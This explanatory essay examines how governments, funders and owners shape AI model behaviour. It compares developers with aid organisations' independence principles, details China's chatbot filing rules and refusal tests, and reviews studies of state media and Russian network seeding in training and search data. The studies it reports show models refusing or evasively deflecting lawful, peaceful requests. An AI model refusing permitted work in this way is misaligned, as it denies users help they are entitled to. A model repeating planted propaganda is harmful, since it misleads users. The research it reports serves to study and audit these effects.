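# Can AI developers keep model behaviour independent of governments and funders?

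## What independence means for an AI model and for an aid organisation

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write new text. A model's behaviour is what it says, how it frames an answer, what it refuses, and what it will do as an agent carrying out tasks for a user. The companies that build these models decide how they behave, and governments, investors and owners often want to change that behaviour.

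An AI developer is independent if it can decide how to respond to governments and funders according to its own published purposes, even when they want something else. A ministry might want a chatbot to stop discussing a massacre, a defence department might want a company to drop its limits on military use, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, or a shareholder might dislike an answer about politics. In each case the developer can comply, bargain, refuse, or leave the country or the contract. An independent developer can still obey laws and take investors' money.

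Aid organisations have faced the same problem for much longer than AI developers. Many depend on government grants, work in wars where those governments take a side, and need permission to operate from people who regard those governments as enemies.

### Where developers set a model's behaviour

A developer first chooses the text a model learns from. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how states and companies could turn methods for controlling models into tools of censorship, describes two ways of cutting that text down. Keyword and web-domain filters can remove particular facts or events, and trained classifiers can remove something vaguer, such as a viewpoint. Only a developer with the whole training pipeline, and the money to train again from scratch, can change a model this way. The effect is also the deepest, because a model cannot produce information that was missing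 from its training text unless later training or the conversation supplies it. Outsiders would struggle to notice the removal, because it looks like an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge. Outsiders can still influence this stage without the developer's knowledge, since a state that controls much of the text in a language affects every model trained on that text.

Post-training comes next and gives the model its manner, opinions and refusals. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the main model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Whoever picks and briefs the raters can therefore choose the model's slant. Other methods use written guidelines instead of raters, so changing the slant takes less work, because the developer only has to edit the document and train again. Anyone else who holds the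 model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do the same with moderate computing power. The changes last, though Ball and Hackemann note that further training or adversarial prompts can undo them.

Outsiders can catch a change in post-training by asking the old and new versions the same questions, but they can rarely tell which stage of training produced the difference. Refusals are especially hard to count. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a researcher can find and count deleted posts on social media, whereas only the user who asked sees a refusal.

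Once the model is running, the company that operates the service can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's conversation, and with filters that block certain questions or answers. This takes little skill and almost no computing power. But Liu and colleagues observe that a limit in the serving software affects only that provider's service, whereas a limit in the weights applies to every downloaded copy. Users have a fair chance of noticing a new system prompt because the model's behaviour changes abruptly and in every conversation, and some have coaxed chatbots into revealing the instructions.

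A usage policy is a contract that lists what customers may not do with a model, without changing the model itself. It applies even to requests the model would fulfil, and the company's management can rewrite it without changing any software. Anyone can read the public version and compare it with last year's. A large customer, such as a government, may negotiate separate terms, which outsiders usually learn about only if one of the parties discloses them.

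The company also decides which countries, firms and accounts can use the model, within the limits of sanctions and export law. People who lose access notice at once, but they often cannot tell whether the cause was a law, a commercial judgement or a private request.

An official who wants results this week will aim at the system prompt, a filter or a contract, while a regulator with years to work can influence the training text, where almost nobody outside the company will see the change.

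### The levers

Ball and Hackemann name two parties that can direct models at scale, states and the companies that train the models. Investors and owners should be added, since they can put pressure on a company from inside. The forms of pressure differ mainly in the consequences a developer faces for refusing.

- Binding law lets a regulator fine a company or close its service. The developer can sue, where courts are independent, or give up the market. Law also changes behaviour beyond its own terms. Liu and colleagues expect developers to refuse too much when a forbidden answer brings a penalty and a needless refusal brings none, which is the mechanism of overcompliance.
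- Purchasing terms work through the government's money. A developer can decline the sale and stay within the law. If it runs one model for all its customers, though, a condition that one agency sets may alter the answers everyone gets.
- Sanctions forbid dealings with listed people, groups or countries. They act on access more than on content, and a company that fears a penalty has reason to shut out lawful users as well.
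- Ownership and investment need no law at all. A controlling owner can give an order, and an investor can withhold the next round of money. Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk, who announced publicly that he would "fix" answers from his company's chatbot Grok with which he disagreed; the model's tone shifted soon afterwards.
- Informal threats leave the least trace. An official hints at an investigation or a lost contract, and the company has no document to challenge in court. Ball and Hackemann report growing pressure from the Trump administration on technology companies to change their models, for instance by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

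### Regulation and capture

Every method of shaping a model suppresses or changes some of its output, so a government's involvement does not by itself prove misuse. Laws against helping someone build a bomb change model behaviour, and hardly anyone objects to them. Ball and Hackemann propose two signs of misuse. One is a violation of internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information. The other is control that serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision.

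The human rights test works well for the suppression of dissent but less well for hate speech, where democracies draw the line in different places, as Ball and Hackemann concede. Whether users can see and contest a decision is easier to check, and it suggests a practical way to tell regulation from capture. A government regulates when it publishes a rule in advance, applies it to all developers alike, lets courts review it, and can describe the harm without referring to its own standing. Capture begins when the treatment of an answer depends on whose interests it affects. China's content rules for chatbots are public, but they protect the authority of the government that wrote them, so publication alone is not enough.

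Liu and colleagues offer a way to test for this from outside. They gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the setting between China, a foreign country and a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also tended to refuse to help organise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. General caution would not explain why the country's name mattered so much. The experiment cannot show that regulation caused the pattern, because models from different countries also differ in training data and design choices. But the method would work as well with the names of two American parties, or of a developer's owner and a rival.

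There is a serious case that elected governments should shape powerful models, perhaps more than they do now. A model that millions consult can change public opinion, and *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for the influence of language models on users' views, reports that the political right and left each fear the other will gain undue influence through particular models. Voters can elect and dismiss a government but not a developer's board, so a developer's "independence" can look like rule by executives. Democracies already regulate what drug makers, banks and broadcasters may sell or say.

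That argument is strong for statutes that a legislature debates and a court can strike down. It is much weaker for purchasing terms drafted by officials, and it gives almost no support to private threats, which voters cannot see and so cannot judge. Incumbents also have a stake in what a model says about them. So the democratic case seems to justify laws on safety, liability and disclosure far better than it justifies instructions about how a model should answer political questions.

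### The four humanitarian principles

Aid organisations cite four principles to explain their presence in wars. OCHA (2023), the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, defines them as follows. Humanity means addressing suffering wherever it occurs. Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities and staying out of political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Impartiality means giving aid according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases. Independence means keeping aid autonomous from the political, economic, military or other objectives that anyone holds in the area where it is delivered.

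The UN adopted independence as a humanitarian principle 12 years after humanity, neutrality and impartiality. Resolution 46/182, the UN General Assembly's *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, passed without a vote in December 1991 and contains only those three principles. It also requires respect for state sovereignty and provides that aid should come with the consent of the affected country. The General Assembly added independence in December 2003 with resolution 58/114, *Strengthening of the coordination of emergency humanitarian assistance of the United Nations* (2004). Sharpe (2023) explains in *It's all relative* that people in 1991 understood independence to mean autonomy from states, which had no role in an organisation made up of states.

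The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote political, religious and economic independence into its statutes in 1921. In 1994 the Red Cross movement and other aid groups drew up a code of conduct whose signatories promise to "endeavour not to act as instruments of government foreign policy", which commits them only to trying. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, counted 871 signatories by November 2020.

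Neutrality and independence don't always go together. Sharpe notes that Oxfam, a large charity, commits itself to impartiality and independence but not to neutrality. Neutrality without independence matters more for AI. A chatbot that gives careful, balanced answers because a government ordered it to is neutral in tone but not independent.

### Why aid organisations need independence to work

Independence helps aid workers gain access to areas held by armed groups, which admit people they believe are not working for the enemy. Bamber-Zryd (2025), in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, puts the number of people living in areas that armed groups control or contest at 204 million. The ICRC was in contact with 64% of the groups it tracked. The groups' own reluctance prevented contact in 2% of cases, and barriers set by states prevented it in 9%. These figures come from the ICRC's own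 delegations, and its long reputation for confidentiality probably earns it a warmer reception than most organisations get.

The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Taliban policy and perceptions towards aid agencies in Afghanistan* summarises about 150 interviews that researchers conducted in 2012 with Taliban members, aid staff and ordinary Afghans. The Taliban leadership required agencies to register and to be neutral. Many Taliban said they had been ready to admit agencies until they saw that the agencies worked only in government-held areas and entered new districts only after troops had "cleared" them. Ashley Jackson, one of the researchers, concluded in the Global Observatory's *For Humanitarian Workers, the Taliban Is a Key to Access in Afghanistan* (2013) that agencies the Taliban saw as neutral and independent had greater access and security.

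The research implied that the Taliban leadership would tolerate agencies with US government funding if they followed its rules, although many local commanders distrusted funds from countries with troops in Afghanistan. The rules required some agencies to pay tax, and the Taliban pressed others to keep women from working in clinics and schools. An agency could therefore convince the Taliban that it was not working for the US government and still give up some of its independence to the Taliban.

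Governments, like armed groups, can deny an aid organisation access over a single link to an intelligence service. In 2012, Pakistan told Save the Children's foreign staff to leave after a doctor accused of helping the CIA look for Osama bin Laden claimed that the charity had introduced him to American intelligence officers, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. Fiona Terry argues in the ICRC's *Taking action, not sides* (2022) that trust depends on consistency, because nobody relies on an organisation that changes its position with public sentiment.

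Good conduct does not always help an aid agency gain access. In *Empty wind*, Jackson and Mubarak (2026) studied more than 50,000 media items from al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that controls parts of Somalia. In its doctrine, the group classes Western aid agencies as hostile because of who they are, whatever they do. It expelled 13 Western aid organisations during the 2011 famine. In practice, al-Shabaab tolerates some outside aid where its own relief falls short, but it can withdraw that tolerance quickly. Independence therefore seems close to necessary for access in many places, but it does not seem to guarantee access anywhere.

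### Limits of the comparison

A charity's directors can justify turning down a grant by pointing to its mission. AI companies seek profit, so a company that turns down a contract has to answer to investors and may see a competitor take the work. This is a difference of degree, because aid organisations have institutional interests too. Sharpe recounts the historian Joël Glasman's argument that the ICRC official Jean Pictet shaped the principle of impartiality partly to defend the ICRC against rivals inside the Red Cross movement.

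Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which covers wars inside a single country, allows any impartial humanitarian body to offer its services to the warring parties, and names the ICRC as an example. No treaty gives an AI company a mandate. The four principles are separate from the right to offer services, and Sharpe finds that whether they bind an organisation depends on where it takes them from. In that respect, the nearest match for an AI company with published rules is a charity that took its principles from a voluntary code.

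The largest difference is that AI companies create the behaviour they want to keep independent. An aid agency can give the same flour to both sides of a war, but someone has to train a model towards some set of answers, so a model free of government influence still reflects its developer's choices. Those choices are also harder to monitor than an aid agency's work. Taliban fighters checked on aid projects through informants inside the agencies, whereas a chatbot's user sees one conversation and cannot tell from it whether the model would treat another person or government the same way.

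## China's content rules for chatbots

China controls what chatbots say about politics through a published law and a numerical test. The law, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by the law firm Sidley, 2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. Its central duty is in Article 4, which says that anyone who provides or uses such a service must "adhere to the core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. The same article forbids content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

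The final rules are milder than the April 2023 draft. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the draft would have required a government safety review for every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version dropped that fine, limited the review to services offered to the public, and asked companies to take effective measures rather than achieve results in every case. Companies can still face penalties under older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

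### The government's reasons

In Digital Policy Alert's translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the official aims in Article 1 are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal attention.

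Officials have kept to that position. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee, makes innovation the first priority and warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself beyond human control. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng argued that unsafe innovation does more damage and so may not count as effective innovation.

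This case is reasonable for most of what the rules cover. The official risk list includes discrimination, leaks of personal information and theft of trade secrets, which regulators in many countries also want chatbots to avoid. The case is much weaker for the political provisions. A ban on harming the nation's image protects the state's reputation, which an accurate answer about a massacre can damage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the Party's focus on "information content risks" unwavering, even as Chinese standards experts address newer dangers such as the spread of open-source models.

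### Filing before release

Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means public chatbots. Providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release (Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing", in which the provider files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

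An app that merely calls a model someone else has filed needs only local registration. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 apps had been registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives 611 filed services and 306 registered apps for November 2025. Every live app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so the CAC can trace a bad answer to the company behind it.

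The provider submits a safety assessment with its filing. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) sets out how to do one. The provider can assess itself or hire an outside agency, and it marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". An in-house report needs the signatures of the provider's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part.

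The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer that objects to Article 4 can stay out of that market, but it cannot run a public chatbot there without complying. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the detailed requirements in TC260-003, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### How the test works

A national standard with almost the same test and the same pass marks took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). DeepSeek was among its drafters.

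1. The provider works from a list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, a group that includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, concern sensitive uses such as medical services.
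2. It samples each source of training text and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then checks the combined text. At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must pass a check by hand, and at least 98% of a larger sample must pass a check by software.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others.
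4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, spread over the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 500 that the model should answer. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.
5. It puts at least 1,000 of the general test questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks, whether people or software do the checking.
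6. It draws at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

The provider should update all the question banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 banned keywords every week. The rules can therefore change in response to events without a new law or amendment.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Of 1,000 answers, 930 are free of the listed risks, which meets the 90% minimum. The chatbot also refuses 288 of 300 forbidden questions, above the minimum of 285. But it fails the test on permitted questions because it refuses 24 of 300, including some plain ones about Chinese history, and the limit is 15. The engineers make the model less cautious and test it again. It now refuses only 12 permitted questions, but it refuses only 279 forbidden ones, which is too few. Making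 the model more or less cautious overall will not solve the problem, so the company has to train it to tell the two sets of questions apart.

Under TC260-003, failing an item does not automatically end the application. The company explains the failure, says how it plans to fix it, and reports that it meets the requirements "partially". The regulator then decides what to do. The company also writes the test questions itself, so it could make passing easier by choosing permitted questions that its model already answers. CAC teams run their own audits, which partly guard against this. The Carnegie Endowment, which Pan and Xu quote, reported that these audits concentrate on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries.

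### Changes in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was still filing services under the 2023 Measures in November 2026, but the government has added related rules. China Services Info's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* reports that an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January, with a new article calling for stronger AI ethical standards and closer monitoring of risks. Separate measures for human-like services such as AI companions followed on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. There have been few filings under the new conditions so far. Of the 133 services that the CAC added in September and October, one offered human-like interaction and three ran on phones.

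The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September, is non-binding guidance. But in the interview 华侨网 carried, Wen called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, so a cautious developer will probably treat it as more than advice.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

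The results on accuracy are less clear. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, meaning they missed the key facts. The figure was about 8% for both BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. If it did, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive political topics, which is evidence against a general lack of ability causing the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one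 released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the Measures having increased refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it.

Most of these models date from 2023, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law because models from different countries also differ in training data and design. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they compared newer models, four Chinese and four American. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests. About a quarter of the possible ways to shuffle the country labels gave a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared without two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

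### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues got better evidence from the experiment in which they changed only a request's setting. They used 216 political requests, all for lawful and peaceful activity. The Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

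American models also refused 23% of the time when the setting was China and almost never elsewhere, so a model can treat China differently without a Chinese regulator. Organising a protest in China is dangerous for the user, which might explain some of these refusals. But the difference was nearly three times as large in the Chinese models, and there is no obvious reason they would put so much more weight on the user's safety.

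The experiment also separated organising from opinion. Some requests asked for help bringing people together, such as for a petition or strike, and others for help with solitary research and writing. Half of the requests supported a government policy and half opposed it. The table gives the share of requests that the Chinese models refused, averaged over all three settings.

| Request | Solitary writing | Organising others |
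|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help to organise people raised the refusal rate by 27 points on average, while opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people peacefully in support of the government, and they refused these more often than requests from people who wanted to criticise it on their own. For non-political activities, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

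This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left harsh criticism alone but removed posts that could help people act together. Even gatherings in support of the government teach people how to organise. American models also showed an organising effect, about half as large.

When requests were in Chinese rather than English, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from about 62 points to about 20, while the effect of organising barely changed. The gap shrank partly because the models more often evaded requests instead of openly refusing them. They sent users to official channels or gave heavily hedged help in 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counts only open refusals would miss these evasions.

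The documents are some evidence that the law caused the behaviour, but they do not prove it. A provider that wants to file has to report whether its model refuses 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them about the authority of the Chinese state. It would be surprising if this requirement had no effect, but it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the test and how much from other sources, such as state media in the training text.

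### Why developers refuse more than the state needs

Liu and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have tolerated a good deal of criticism because complaints help the government identify corrupt officials and failing policies. Developers don't get this benefit, so they have a strong incentive to restrict their chatbots more than the rules require, much as banks block lawful transfers for fear of counterterrorism penalties. The managers who sign the safety assessment also have a personal reason to be cautious.

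The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has given companies reason to worry. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology", and its public report named companies that had tightened their controls. According to Pan and Xu, it credited BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and the security company 360 with blocking politically sensitive content more accurately.

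The 42% refusal rate for solitary criticism is the best sign of overcompliance, because the models could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to label the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three models that never declined the task labelled solitary criticism as harmless to public order, in the sense that it mobilised nobody, 95% of the time. They still refused much of it. In a stranger case reported by Pan and Xu, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

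The 5% limit on refusing permitted questions should restrain this, and it is the only part of the test that protects users from too much censorship. But the standard does not require companies to include any critical questions among the permitted ones. A model can pass by answering questions about the National People's Congress and the lives of revolutionary martyrs, and still refuse to help someone write a complaint about pension reform.

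Another possible explanation is that training against ordinary dangers, such as violence, made the models wary of anything that resembles unrest. Liu and colleagues cannot rule out this explanation or the influence of the training text. The state may also want more refusals than the social media research implies. Officials may find criticism from a chatbot harder to tolerate than a citizen's angry post, because the government has allowed the chatbot onto the market.

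### What travels when developers publish the weights

The standard tells providers to screen what users type with keywords and classifiers, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes asked the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and people who download them avoid the limits that the company applies in its own service.

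The test, however, encourages developers to put restrictions in the weights, where they are copied along with the model. GB/T 45654-2025 applies the 90% pass mark to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot meet it by placing a filter in front of an unrestricted model. For models that run on phones and other devices, the standard also requires a keyword filter on the device, which the provider must update whenever the device is online. That filter is separate software, so someone who runs published weights on a private server can leave it out.

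Researchers have not yet measured well how much of a chatbot's refusal comes from the company's service and how much from the model's weights. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's content filter as refusals, so their 86% figure includes both. They also tested two small models with published weights, one Chinese and the other Meta's Llama. Together, these refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of those set elsewhere, but the combined rates are weak evidence about Chinese weights in particular. It is plausible that a model keeps its political limits when someone else runs its weights, but their experiments did not test this directly.

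China's content rules matter most to people abroad who build on Chinese models. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, whose intended users raised concerns about censorship. A foreign company can inherit a model's refusals without knowing it, because people testing a geology chatbot are unlikely to ask about political topics such as Tiananmen Square.

Such a company can retrain the model, which should be easier if the original developer trained it to withhold facts than if the developer filtered them out of the training text. But the company may not know which happened. A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may have been trained to withhold the facts about him, or those facts may have been missing from its training text.

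## State-controlled media in training data

A government can also change what a foreign chatbot says without asking its developer for anything, so the developer has no request to refuse. The news the government scripts and the criticism it censors shape the web text that models learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence from Chinese newspapers to American chatbots in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

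### Following the text into the models

China's central government sometims sends newspapers a script to print. Waight and colleagues took about 530,000 articles that appear to follow such scripts and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They looked for long overlaps between these articles and CulturaX, an open training set built from a public archive of web pages. More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64% of its Chinese portion. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term.

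The match rate for state media is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts copied text for state media but only original pages for Wikipedia. When the researchers counted copied text for both, the ratio was still 12 to 1. Most of the matching documents shared some passages with state articles rather than reprinting them, and only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

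OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data and could have removed state media from it, so the researchers tested whether commercial models could recite such text. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state media from other Chinese web text, gave five models the first ten words of each, and counted near-exact completions. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state media phrases were harder to predict than the common ones, so the models had probably seen the text rather than guessed it. That doesn't mean the text changed their answers, since a model can memorise a slogan and still criticise it.

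Testing whether state-controlled media affects a model's answers requires changing its training text and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, an older Meta model with published weights and very little Chinese in its training. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted but state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer described China as a democratic country.

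This is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect, but its training setup is the least like commercial training. The state articles came last in training, and models tend to retain recent text better. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could dilute their effect. The 80% figure is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model, but a poor guide to how far it has shifted ChatGPT.

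### Asking in two languages

The extra training had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they too should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China and 52.8%, close to chance, when it was not. When an AI model judged answers to a larger set of questions, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

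Models' responses may be more favourable to China in Chinese because people who write in Chinese think better of China, whether or not the state scripts what they write. Waight and colleagues treat this as their main difficulty. National pride would not explain why some models' responses were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, although Chinese writers may well like Russia more than English-language writers do. Developers might also post-train their models differently in each language.

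The researchers repeated the test with 952 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They found the same pattern, so it was not limited to questions they had made up. The test gives little indication of how many people the slant reaches. About 1.7% of the Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations they sampled concerned Chinese politics, and in nearly half of these the user asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay.

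The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the difference was absent or slightly reversed. This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media also differ from the others in wealth, culture and how much they publish online. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so general politeness in some languages is not the cause. The pattern mostly held when they compared the national-language answers with answers in Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

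### How strong the combined case is

Each result can be explained without state media influence. A commercial developer might have filtered out the state media text found in CulturaX, memorised phrases might not affect the opinions a model expresses, and Chinese speakers might sincerely hold the views they write. Waight and colleagues argue that the influence of state media on training text is the best explanation because it accounts for all six studies, whereas a sceptic needs a different explanation for each.

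This evidence is persuasive about the existence and direction of the influence, but it does not establish its size. Nobody has trained a large commercial model twice, once with state media and once without, so the share of the language gap that comes from scripts is unknown. The audits also do not separate the effect of favourable text that a state adds from the effect of critical text that it removes. This distinction matters because a developer can delete propaganda but cannot train on articles that censorship prevented anyone from writing.

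### Newer models

The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have "essentially retired" them, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore repeated the phrase test, the two-language test and the country comparison on newer models. Their *Model Audit* found that every model, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, remained more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

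He also reports that newer models complete far more of the state phrases, though some of this rise may come from changes in method. *Memorization Evidence*, the replication's page on this test, explains that the new models, unlike the old ones, were told to continue the text without comment and given more room to answer. Larger models generally memorise more, so a real increase is still likely.

The replication excluded questions that a model refused, including nearly a quarter of those put to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals can follow a government's wishes too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests in which Meta's Oversight Board sent ten models requests from Australia for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Gemini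 3 Pro often cited Thai and Cambodian laws against insulting the king, which did not apply to the user. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

### Deliberate seeding

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was unintentional. Pravda, a Russian network of websites, looks more deliberate. It republishes state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then reported that leading chatbots repeated the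 network's false claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from questions about obscure stories that no reputable outlet had covered. They explain this as a "data void", in which the chatbot searches the web, finds only bad sources and uses them. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for including in its count answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

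Later studies report higher figures, mostly because they tested cases where the problem is worst. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that about 70% of answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The think tank Demos tested claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet. About one in six of 3,000 answers backed the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

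The language of the question also affects which sources assistants cite, and Alyukov and colleagues asked only in English. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. An assistant can cite a source without endorsing it, and the share of answers citing these sources did not rise before the vote.

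Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots that search the web while they answer. A planted page can affect such a chatbot within days, but the developer can block the site just as quickly. Evidence that planted text has changed a model's weights is much weaker. Planted text seems to work on obscure topics and in some languages, but to have little effect on questions that good sources cover well.

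### What a developer could do

Developers can filter state-controlled media out of training data, and at least one has tried. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, removed websites that the EU has sanctioned, including the Pravda network. Tilde then used software to sort the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and dropped those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of Russian documents. The company's reason is that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so Russian text on the subject mostly gives one side.

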